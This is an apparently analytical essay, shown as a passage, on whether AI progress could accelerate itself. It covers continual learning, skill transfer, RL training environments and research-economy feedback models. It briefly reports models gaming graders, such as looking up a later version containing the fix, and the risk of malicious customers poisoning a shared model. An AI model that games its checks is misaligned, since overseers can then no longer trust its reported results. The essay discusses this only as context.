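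In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed doubts that automated researchers working only inside a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test them on. The new benchmarks provide part of such a set, because they were designed to include facts that models couldn't know beforehand. But a laboratory that kept optimising for 120 tasks might get an algorithm that learned those tasks well and little else. The laboratory would also need records of long jobs, or months of real work, to find out whether an assistant was still improving after half a year.

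### Learning from thousands of copies

Continual learning could do more for AI than it does for people, because copies of a model might share what they learn. If 100,000 copies each worked for one day and combined their lessons, the model would gain 400 years of work experience. Patel thinks an AI that learned nearly every job this way could become superintelligent without further improvement in algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

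He describes one way this might work, which he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do different jobs, and the company would train a central model on what they all learned, then send out improved agents. Better agents would attract more customers, who would provide more experience to train on.

But the copies' lessons would overlap. The first thousand AI consultants might learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't. Patel suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If it grew with the square root of that number, for example, a thousandfold increase in copies would multiply the benefit by about 32.

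As in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for revenue and training compute, this loop would accelerate AI by itself only if

(rise in use from 1 percent more capability) × (rise in capability from 1 percent more experience) > 1.

If a 1% increase in experience raised capability by 0.5%, a 1% increase in capability would have to raise use by more than 2%. Both numbers are guesses until a company runs such a system.

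Every additional working copy also needs chips. Improvement through learning on the job is therefore a form of the economic loop, in which customers provide experience to learn from as well as money, rather than a software explosion on a fixed supply of chips.

Patel's forecasts differ on who would benefit from continual learning. In December 2025, he expected the first versions to be crude and rivals to copy them quickly, so no company would gain a large lead. In August 2026, he wrote that the company with the best model would pull further ahead, because it would attract more users and learn more from them. He added that laboratories would have to release their best models sooner. By his account, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and in future a similar delay would mean missing four months of learning from customers.

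Customers could slow this by refusing to share their data. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to those who agree, or to withhold their best models from those who refuse. He acknowledges that combining many customers' updates may be harder than updating one customer's model, but assumes someone will solve this too. A shared model would also need protection from malicious customers, who could try to teach it harmful behaviour that would spread to everyone else.

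### If the solution comes early or late

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person. In December, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the lack of it was a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Others are more optimistic. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods that change a model's weights may be closer than most people assume. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

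Solving on-the-job learning early, say by 2028, would strengthen the economic loop considerably. Firms could train an AI assistant much as they train a new employee, without first writing down how everything works, and AI companies could sell AI that does whole jobs instead of helping with separate tasks. But AI labs would probably benefit first, since they wouldn't have to ask customers for data and they run enough agents to use a private set of weights efficiently. Both loops could therefore speed up at nearly the same time.

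If continual learning were solved only in the mid-2030s, the economic loop would be at risk of stalling, because on present spending trends investors would expect trillions of dollars a year in sales by about 2030. AI companies could still earn money from coding and customer service, but on Patel's account AI couldn't replace most office workers. Spending on chips would probably have to slow years before the mid-2030s.

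AI research might be automated before AI can learn on the job. The research leaves behind code, logs and measured results, so an agent could learn more from written records in a laboratory than in an accounts department. If those records were enough to automate most of the research, the automated researchers could work on continual learning themselves and solve it sooner. If research judgement turned out to be as hard to write down as how to play the saxophone, people would have to keep directing the work, and a slowdown in chip purchases would mean they could run fewer experiments on continual learning.

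## Would faster AI research produce AI that is good at everything else?

Automated researchers can find out within hours whether a new training method makes a model better at writing code, because the code either passes its tests or fails. It is much harder to tell whether the same method makes the model better at drafting contracts, because a badly worded clause may do no harm until two companies dispute its meaning years later. Rapid progress in AI research could therefore produce a model that is excellent at programming but mediocre at law, management or biology. Whether it does depends largely on transfer, the degree to which skill in one field carries over to others.

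### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by dividing AI's capabilities in two. Narrow capabilities help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow ones, so software could keep accelerating while AI became useful to hospitals and law firms much more slowly. They admit the division is too clean. Easily checked tasks include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, and progress there would have some economic value.

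Broad ability accelerates only under an extra condition. Better algorithms raise broad ability by some amount, and that amount may shrink as algorithms improve. Software progress has to speed up by more than this effect shrinks. In symbols:

software accelerates if d + n × m > 1

broad ability accelerates if d + n × m + q > 1

- d is the percentage change in the speed of software improvement (dA/dt) that follows directly from 1 percent better algorithms.
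- m is the percentage rise in narrow ability from 1 percent better algorithms.
- n is the percentage rise in the speed of software improvement from 1 percent more narrow ability.
- q, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in the effect of algorithms on broad ability when algorithms improve by 1 percent. It is negative if the effect shrinks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that d + n × m is 1.2 and q is −0.3. After software efficiency has doubled ten times, it grows four times as fast as it did at the start. But each further improvement raises broad ability only an eighth as much, so broad ability grows half as fast as it did at the start.

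Even in that case, broad ability could be improving quickly. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast. With that speed-up, broad ability would still be growing four times as fast after the ten doublings as it did before automation. So a sceptic has to argue that transfer is weak from the start or fades very quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that q is close to zero for AI capabilities as a whole. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and has risen steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. But benchmarks need tasks that can be scored, so the index could keep rising while AI fell behind at work that is hard to score. The guess also assumes that better algorithms affect ability in the same way as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues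 themselves think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

Progress could be uneven within AI research too. If two steps in training each use half the compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only roughly doubles, and further gains have to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and to help less with designing new architectures. Automated researchers might therefore raise benchmark scores for some time without finding the breakthroughs that would let a model learn unfamiliar work efficiently.

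### "The Goodhart Singularity"

Reed goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay from May 2026. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep doing better on its own tests and seem close to superintelligence, yet be unable to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease.

Reed's first premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, but they have not come close to practising law and have kept losing at tic-tac-toe. Reed attributes this unevenness to what the models trained on. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) supports the premise by comparing DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero with OpenAI's GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, because it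 had trained only on Go. GPT-3 trained on varied text and could write essays, translate and program.

But GPT-3 could also do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained on, so variety in training may matter more than practice at each job. Zvi Mowshowitz asked Mechanize's founders why, if AI can already do some of a travel agent's tasks, it should take long to learn the others. The MIT study of text-based work found gradual gains across many tasks, which also suggests that abilities tend to rise together. Those gains came from models trained on very broad data, though, and a laboratory that concentrated on AI research might not repeat them.

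Reed next argues that AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most kinds of work. The internet is full of writing about jobs but has few records of people doing them, so training a model on it is like teaching chess from commentary without showing any games. Programming is the main exception, because published code is the work itself. Reed admits that this premise is partly a guess.

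It fits some jobs better than others. A negotiation may leave no useful record, but accountants, claims handlers and lawyers leave spreadsheets, emails and successive drafts. For much office work, the obstacle is getting access to data that already exists. Employers own these records, and AI companies can try to buy them or work with the firms that make office software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the training-environment business for Epoch AI, mention Anthropic's partnership with the biology software company Benchling and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site.

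Reed then argues that more efficient learning could not make up for missing data, because even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would not help if there were no relevant data. But a new employee also starts without any records of the firm and learns the job within months, helped by years of less relevant experience. A model that learned as well as a person could start with little information about a firm and catch up. Reed also doubts that researchers could test such a model inside a data centre, but this objection is weaker, since they would need only enough problems to compare learning methods, not data on every job.

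Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap either, because automated researchers can't score work they don't yet understand. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. At that rate, a model that passed 80 percent of the tasks might produce acceptable repairs for little more than 40 percent. If automatic grading is this unreliable for code, it is probably even less reliable for management. But an imperfect test can still guide progress if experts regularly check samples of the graded work and correct the test.

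Reed's more speculative objection, drawn from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, is that some information doesn't exist until people act in a market. Nobody knows whether a new restaurant will succeed until customers choose whether to come back, so no simulation can contain the answer. This is convincing for starting businesses or winning elections, but not for preparing a tax return or calculating the load on a bridge, where the answer doesn't depend on customers' tastes. People also open restaurants without knowing whether they will succeed, so an AI could match them by guessing too. The objection is stronger against AI that is far superior to people at everything than against AI that can do most jobs.

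If all the premises held, AI would have to learn most work by doing it throughout the economy. Reed allows one alternative, that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy themselves, at great expense. Two entrepreneurs in Helsinki, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, are already doing this on a small scale, according to The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026). They built automated biotech laboratories to teach AI practical experimental work, then had an AI agent manage the construction of another, with a budget of about $500,000. The agents run only simple, undergraduate-level experiments so far, but the project suggests that a company can buy some real-world practice without waiting for a whole industry to adopt AI.

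The time needed for testing may be harder to reduce. The Irish Times also quotes an investor who met an entrepreneur with no employees and a drug already in animal testing. AI agents had chosen the disease and designed the trial. The agents may have done that quickly, but the entrepreneur still has to wait for results from the animals, and later from patients, to learn whether those were good choices.

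### Mechanize's simulated jobs

Mechanize's founders agree with Reed that models mostly learn what they practise, but they think simulations can provide much of the practice. Mechanize compared each of its tasks to a take-home test for a job applicant. An engineer built one as follows:

1. Find something that leading models do badly, such as asking the right colleague before making an important design decision.
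2. Write the instructions and set up the software in which the model will work.
3. Write a grader, which combines automatic tests with a checklist that another language model uses to judge the solution.
4. Study many attempts by leading models to make sure they fail for lack of skill. A test that looks for a name the model had no way of knowing, for example, is unfair.

This took one engineer about a week, and checking the grader took the most time. By Mechanize's account, a week is the time for a single task, and an environment bundles several. Progress of this kind is therefore even more piecemeal than Reed suggests in writing that a whole environment takes a week.

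In training, a model attempts the same task many times, often 64, and whatever it did in the better attempts is strengthened. The model learns nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent at the start, and a laboratory might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. Laboratories therefore keep needing harder tasks as models improve.

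Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, acknowledge that models trained this way become very good at the tasks they practise but don't do well on unfamiliar ones. They blame the data rather than the algorithms. A month later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predicted that training on thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks, just as training on varied text did for GPT-3. (RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

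They estimate that this would take tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of human work. For comparison, the model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each without a break. If each new task represented 40 hours of work, 10,000 years of nonstop work would be about 2.2 million tasks. If an engineer needed a week to build each task, building them all would take 44,000 engineers a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so the tasks could cost $4.4 billion at the top of that range. A leading laboratory could afford that (OpenAI's research compute alone was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026) but would struggle to find the engineers.

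Barnett and colleagues propose a shortcut called "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing piece of software from a detailed description. Grading is fairly simple because the original program serves as the answer, and there is plenty of software to copy. But they doubt that this would lead to full automation, because a model could become a sophisticated programmer without learning high-level management or planning outside software.

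The founders therefore think training must eventually cover ordinary work. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a simple scoring script can't tell whether an AI would make a good lawyer, because a lawyer has to build arguments, put information in context and win in court. They want experts to spend months designing simulations that reward these skills. They also expect software engineering to be among the first office jobs to be partly automated but among the last to be fully automated, because engineers also have to deal with vague customer requests and with other teams.

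Mechanize's business depended on this being right. If programming skill carried over freely to law and management, laboratories would have no reason to buy simulations of those jobs. If automated researchers could write good tasks themselves, laboratories wouldn't need outside engineers either, and Mechanize said AI was already doing part of that work. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated that a laboratory would soon spend about $2,400 of compute on each task over its lifetime, so paying only $100 for the task would be wasteful. That is reasonable if models learn much more from good tasks than from cheap ones, but Mechanize would also earn more if laboratories accepted the argument.

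Mercor (2025), which also sells training data, similarly argues that AI will need human trainers as long as people can do tasks that agents can't. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and Erdil and Besiroglu defended the economic loop before they had anything to sell. But Mechanize mainly sold programming tasks, so its commercial success isn't evidence that simulations can teach law or management.

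### Could laboratories generate the practice themselves?

AI companies need a new source of data in any case. Chan and colleagues note that, on present trends, the internet won't supply new data fast enough after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. In mathematics and programming, companies have avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

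AI can already build some of the exercises too. In NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, a coding agent created an environment for counting objects in pictures and used it to train a small model. The model's accuracy rose from 25.0 to 96.9 percent. This is an easy case, because a program that draws nine circles can record nine as the right answer. NVIDIA reports the gain only on the counting task, so the result doesn't show that the model improved at anything else.

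Human experts are building simulations of messier jobs. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which relays a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow maker with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. Another simulation is a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents. A language model could write more documents like these cheaply, but grading a model's work on the tasks is harder. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as a key mark of quality, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. One common way for a model to cheat when asked to fix a program is to look up a later version that already contains the fix.

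Models that learned more efficiently would need fewer exercises, and there is a lot of room for improvement. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but a model learning by trial and error may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets any. Pass-or-fail feedback contains at most one bit of information, and at a success rate of 2 percent it contains about a seventh of a bit on average.

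Some researchers are pursuing new learning methods. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes a laboratory that plans to automate its own research and use it to develop learning algorithms beyond today's. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that a narrow system aimed only at raising benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very little data, and that broad ability could then catch up quickly.

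Past progress gives mixed support for this hope. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress has come from better data, such as better-filtered training text. Filtering is probably a one-time gain. If Millidge is right, the efficiency figures overstate laboratories' experience in making models learn more from the same data. But they also cite Anson Ho and others, who found that most algorithmic progress does let models get more out of their data. In that case, data need not become a bottleneck.

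### Does skill at maths and code carry over?

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from people who sell training data. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a large supplier, said that "some amount of generalization happens" but with "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well to other abilities. Both would lose business if a few kinds of task were enough to teach everything, so their statements should get somewhat less weight.

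Laboratories' purchases are better evidence. Laboratories began by training models on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and then started paying for environments in which models practise filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. If training on code had made models reliable at office work, laboratories would have had much less reason to pay for office practice. The purchases don't rule out partial transfer, however. A model might learn most of the skills it needs from programming alone and still need practice with a particular accounting system before a customer would trust it.

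Models have also become better at ordinary work. SemiAnalysis credits the newer training with making them more usable in Excel and PowerPoint. It also describes GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. But laboratories now train models on office tasks, so a higher GDPval score doesn't show how much of the skill carried over from code. To find out, researchers would have to train a model only on tasks with checkable answers, then have human experts compare its legal or managerial work with that of an otherwise identical model.

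Optimists reply that poor environments have held models back, and that better ones will bring a jump in ability. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* takes a sceptical view of this claim. In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected such a jump. Eight months later, after laboratories had greatly expanded their training, Rane still described the limits on generalization as fundamental. That is one supplier's opinion, and laboratories may still be far short of the 10,000 years of tasks that Barnett and colleagues had in mind.

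This evidence suggests that gains in AI research transfer only partly to other work. Faster AI research would probably quickly improve AI at other work that computers can check, including software and much of mathematics, and more slowly improve it at law, management and laboratory biology. The research loop would then depend on the economic loop for data as well as chips, at least until automated researchers found a much better way for AI to learn.

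Reed concludes from this dependence that hospitals, manufacturers and armies with detailed records of their own work may have more bargaining power over AI companies than they realise. Reed thinks Europe could benefit because of its long industrial history. If these organisations refuse to share their records, an AI company might enter their industries and compete with them to collect the data itself.

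## What happens when both loops run together?

Automated researchers need chips and data, which cost money. A laboratory that sells more AI can therefore pay for more research, which gives it better AI to sell. Because the research loop and the economic loop reinforce each other, a forecaster who tests them separately may wrongly conclude that neither can make AI progress accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 growth condition already covers both loops running together. It sums the returns to research and the returns from copying workers and machines, and only the total has to exceed 1.

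### Two loops that fade on their own

Suppose an AI company's progress depends only on its software and its stock of chips. The table uses invented numbers to show how strongly each affects itself and the other.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which software improves | +0.7% | +0.6% |
| Speed at which the company adds chips | +0.3% | +0.6% |

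- Better software supplies more automated research labour, but ideas get harder to find. One percent better software therefore makes software improve only 0.7 percent faster.
- One percent more chips lets the company run more experiments and more automated researchers, so software improves 0.6 percent faster.
- Better software attracts customers, whose money lets the company add chips 0.3 percent faster.
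- Chips earn money that buys further chips. But each addition earns less than the last, so one percent more chips speeds up purchases by only 0.6 percent.

Growth slows when either loop runs without the other. If the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of software cuts software's growth rate by 19 percent, so after ten doublings software is growing at an eighth of its original rate. If software is fixed, each doubling of the chip stock cuts the growth rate of chips by 24 percent.

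To find out what happens when both grow, mathematicians treat the table as a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of the whole system:

0.65 + √(0.05² + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 1.08

Here 0.65 is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, the effects of software and chips on themselves, and 0.05 is half the difference between them. The result is above 1, so growth accelerates. When both of these effects are below 1, there is a simpler test that gives the same answer:

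(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) < 0.6 × 0.3

The left side, 0.12, measures how far the two loops fall short on their own, and the right side, 0.18, measures how much they help each other. If one percent more chips made software improve only 0.4 percent faster, the right side would also be 0.12. The eigenvalue would then be exactly 1, and growth would stay steady.

Acceleration in the original example is gentle. Chips eventually grow by 0.6 percent for every 1 percent improvement in software. While software doubles ten times, chips multiply 64-fold, and the growth rate of software rises by only about half. Without the additional chips, that growth rate would have fallen to an eighth of its starting value.

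This changes what Erdil and Barnett's argument about compute implies. If research depends heavily on experiments, a fixed stock of chips soon limits it, but buying more chips then helps a great deal. A severe bottleneck could therefore rule out a software explosion on existing chips while still letting research and revenue accelerate AI together, at the pace companies can add chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies similar mathematics to groups of companies. Laboratories hire each other's staff, use the same software and learn from each other's discoveries, so the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even if every laboratory is below it. For example, if two laboratories each have a loop strength of 0.8 on their own and gain 0.3 from each other, their combined strength is 1.1. Measuring the loop inside one company could therefore miss part of the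 feedback.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues put these ideas into a general model in their 2026 working paper on innovation networks. They divide research into sectors, and progress or automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Within each sector, ideas get harder to find.

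Automation strengthens both technological feedback, in which discoveries pass from sector to sector and back, and economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the test is again whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds 1. The matrix has a row for each thing that accumulates, such as software, chips or data.

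Davidson and colleagues then run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give an infinite value, within six years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a model can still be useful if it describes a large part of the rise before something stops the growth.

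A much simpler equation shows why the date is so sensitive. Suppose software grows at a continuous rate g, and each 1 percent improvement raises that growth rate by θ percent. Then

years to the singularity = 1/(θ × g).

If software efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1. A singularity in six years then requires a θ of about 0.15. The software and chips in the earlier example have a θ of 0.06, which puts the singularity about 15 years away, and a θ of 0.01 would put it about 90 years away. Researchers can't yet measure the strength of the loops precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

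Most of the acceleration also comes late. In the six-year case, the growth rate takes three years to double, a year and a half to double again, and nine months to double a third time. For the first few years, people might see progress only somewhat faster than today's.

### What the six-year result depends on

The simulation's most important assumption is that AI can do all software research. The six years presumably start when it can, which could be many years from now.

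How much the 5 percent automation in other sectors matters depends on the strength of the software loop. If r, the returns to research effort, is well above 1 on fixed chips, software accelerates by itself, and automation elsewhere only makes the singularity arrive sooner. If r is slightly below 1, a small contribution from chip design or higher output could determine whether growth explodes at all. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

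Automating 5 percent of a sector's research may also achieve very little if the tasks people still do limit overall progress. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises the sector's research effort by about 41 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour raises it by only about 5 percent.

Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over more tasks quickly enough. In the same example with an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the tasks would let research effort double, and automating 90 percent would let it rise tenfold. But the result then depends on a forecast of how fast AI will take over chip design, laboratory work and other research. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, in which automation continues at about its historical pace, has similar feedback but produces very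 little acceleration for decades.

The trends behind the simulation may be misleading too, if much past software progress depended on ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The joint model is less vulnerable to this than a software-only model because its economy can supply more chips, but progress would then have to wait for those chips. Another problem, raised in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that a vast number of automated researchers may not work in parallel as effectively as past researchers did.

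Ord objects to the use of continuous equations, in which every tiny improvement immediately contributes to the next. In reality, an AI system has to design, test and train its successor first. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it can never fall below three months, AI can complete at most 24 loops in six years. Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite, however large the gains.

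This limit would disappear if the generation time kept shrinking, for example if each training run took 75 percent as long as the last. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could keep shrinking towards zero.

Ord's objection mainly casts doubt on the last part of the simulation, when progress would have to double in less time than it takes to train a model or equip a data centre. It doesn't rule out very fast growth, because progress can be faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time. Ord thinks this is the normal outcome of a strong loop.

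Ord also notes that the model could be too conservative, because it treats better AI as more workers and leaves out gains in intelligence.

### Adding money to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues give a more detailed condition for acceleration, which shows where money enters the loop. It adds together three kinds of feedback:

n × m/(1 − d) + y × (t + u) + y × m × (e + k)/(1 − d) > 1

The table explains each symbol and gives an invented value for it.

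| Symbol | Percentage rise in | After a 1% rise in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Speed of software improvement | Algorithmic efficiency, through its direct effect on research | 0.5 |
| n | Speed of software improvement | AI capability | 0.4 |
| m | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 |
| y | Revenue or economic output | AI capability | 0.6 |
| t | AI capability | Training compute | 0.5 |
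| u | AI capability | Data | 0.5 |
| e | Speed of software improvement | Experimental compute | 0.1 |
| k | Speed of software improvement | Compute for running automated researchers | 0.1 |

The first term, n × m/(1 − d), represents the research loop. Dividing by 1 − d accounts for how existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder. With the example values, this term is 0.4.

The second term, y × (t + u), is the part of the economic loop that works through training compute and data rather than through algorithms. It equals 0.6 in the example.

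The third term combines the two loops. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which raises revenue. That revenue pays for experiments and automated researchers, which lead to still better algorithms. This adds 0.12, bringing the total to 1.12, so AI progress accelerates even though each term is below 1.

These values give the same matrix as the software and chips example, if "chips" there also includes data and anything else the company buys to improve its AI. If extra compute didn't directly help research, e and k would be zero and the total would be exactly 1. The total and the eigenvalue are different numbers, but both cross 1 at the same point.

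The formula assumes that the direct effect d is below 1 and that the second term can't accelerate AI by itself. It also assumes that additions to every kind of compute and to data rise in proportion to revenue or output. If revenue rises by 10 percent, for example, a company adds 10 percent more training compute, experimental compute, compute for automated researchers and data each year than it otherwise would.

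The result can depend on that last assumption. If chip factories are already full, a rush of orders may mostly raise prices. If one percent more revenue increased these additions by only 0.8 percent, the second and third terms would shrink by a fifth and the total would fall to 0.976, just below the threshold. Data may respond even less to revenue, since thousands of customers can provide an AI system with much the same information. Optimistic investors may strengthen the response by advancing much more money when a laboratory's sales rise.

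Researchers have little evidence about y, the effect of capability on revenue or output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. This suggests that y is still small for the economy as a whole, but it could be much larger for an AI company whose sales grow rapidly after each new model. For now, the joint loop probably runs mainly through the revenue and fundraising of a few companies.

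Cunningham and colleagues' own numerical estimate of today's loop leaves out the second and third terms, so it could understate the combined feedback.

Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, put more weight on production than on research. They find that fully automating production would robustly and greatly raise growth because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself. Korinek also co-wrote the innovation network paper, so the two papers are parts of a shared body of work rather than rival results.

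### Why software moves first

A company can install a better model on all its chips at almost the same time once the model is trained, but a chip factory or power station takes years to build. The joint loop could therefore be strong enough to accelerate AI and still take a long time to do so.

Burtsev calculates how delay limits the speed of growth. The loop can multiply a gain only once per development cycle, however much research a laboratory does. If it multiplies each gain by 1.5, the effect can grow fivefold in a year with a three-month cycle, but by only 22 percent a year with a two-year cycle, which is roughly the time needed for a new factory.

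80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives similar timescales. It suggests the loop through better algorithms might take a few months and the others five to 20 years.

In the software and chips example, suppose software doubles every six months today and automation at first makes progress eight times as fast. While the company waits for more chips, its software would improve about a thousandfold in a little under two years before progress fell back to its old pace. Further acceleration would then require more hardware. If new factories and data centres later gave the company ten times as many chips, its software would improve about four times as fast.

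Companies would keep receiving chips from existing factories in the meantime. If their stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, the extra chips alone would roughly double the speed of software improvement each year. That could prevent the slowdown for as long as investors kept paying and data centers had room for the chips.

Finding sites for data centres is already a problem in the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. An automated researcher could quickly design a more efficient data centre, but the company would still need permission to build it.

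### From software to factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how rapid software progress could spread to physical production. They expect AI to automate thinking before manual work, and production to accelerate more slowly than software. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, companies would need years to build millions of them.

In the first stage, AI systems would direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones, and reorganise whole factories. This would not require advanced robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that more productive workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work could double it again. Together, these changes would increase output about tenfold, which could happen fairly quickly if workers and governments accepted them.

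This estimate is very optimistic because it relies on differences between average and outstanding workers and firms, and some of those differences may come from better equipment, easier customers or luck. Even a much smaller gain in building data centres and chip factories would help the joint loop before robots could replace the builders.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over physical work, including the production of more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the robot population could double at first:

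- American manufacturers use buildings and equipment worth about twice what they produce in a year. If all their output went into making more of the same, the stock would double in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under skilled AI management might need a year or less.
- A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do work worth $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months. The need to build new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour could bring it back to about a year.

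The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, so even a one-year doubling time would be a dramatic change. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with the researcher Damon Binder, reports a similar figure from a different method. Binder used tables of what each industry buys from the others and found that a self-replicating economy with free labour could double roughly every year. These estimates show how fast production might grow once machines could do all the work, but they are much less informative about how soon that will happen.

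Robot production could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on past cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number of robots initially doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take about two to six years at those rates, compared with ten years if the technology didn't improve. But factories would have to be built faster and faster, and they acknowledge that one type of equipment whose costs fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

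They also describe a third stage, in which microscopic machines build almost anything and double in days or weeks. This stage is far more speculative, since it is based partly on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce. They call the whole analysis a rough research note and say people could choose to stop the expansion at any stage.

Long before that third stage, robot factories could supply AI companies with more chips and electricity, restarting software progress that had slowed for lack of compute. Better software would then improve the robots and the factories that make them.

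The economic loop could also come first, as Erdil and Barnett expect. Automated research would then start with far more compute. In the software and chips example, starting with ten times as many chips would make the first stage of software progress about four times as fast. A delay in automating AI research could therefore make the eventual software explosion faster.

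## Has AI progress begun to accelerate itself?

A laboratory can speed up without any feedback loop. If its engineers start writing code twice as fast but spend the saved time waiting for experiments, its AI improves no faster than before. If it also doubles its number of chips, its AI probably will improve faster, but the chips may be the reason. There is a feedback loop only if AI's help with the research makes AI improve faster. Forecasters therefore need to measure separately how fast researchers work, how fast AI improves, and how much of any change AI has caused.

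### How much faster do researchers work?

Most figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues collected the earlier results in the table. The last two come from METR's investigation of Anthropic, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Period | Who was working with AI | Speed of work compared with no AI |
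|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Experienced open-source programmers, in a study by Becker and colleagues | Slower |
| Early 2026 | Technical workers, by their own estimate | 1.4 to 2 times |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff with Claude Mythos Preview, by their own estimate | About 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff with Claude Mythos 5, by their own estimate | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff with the best internal model, by their own estimate | About 12 times |

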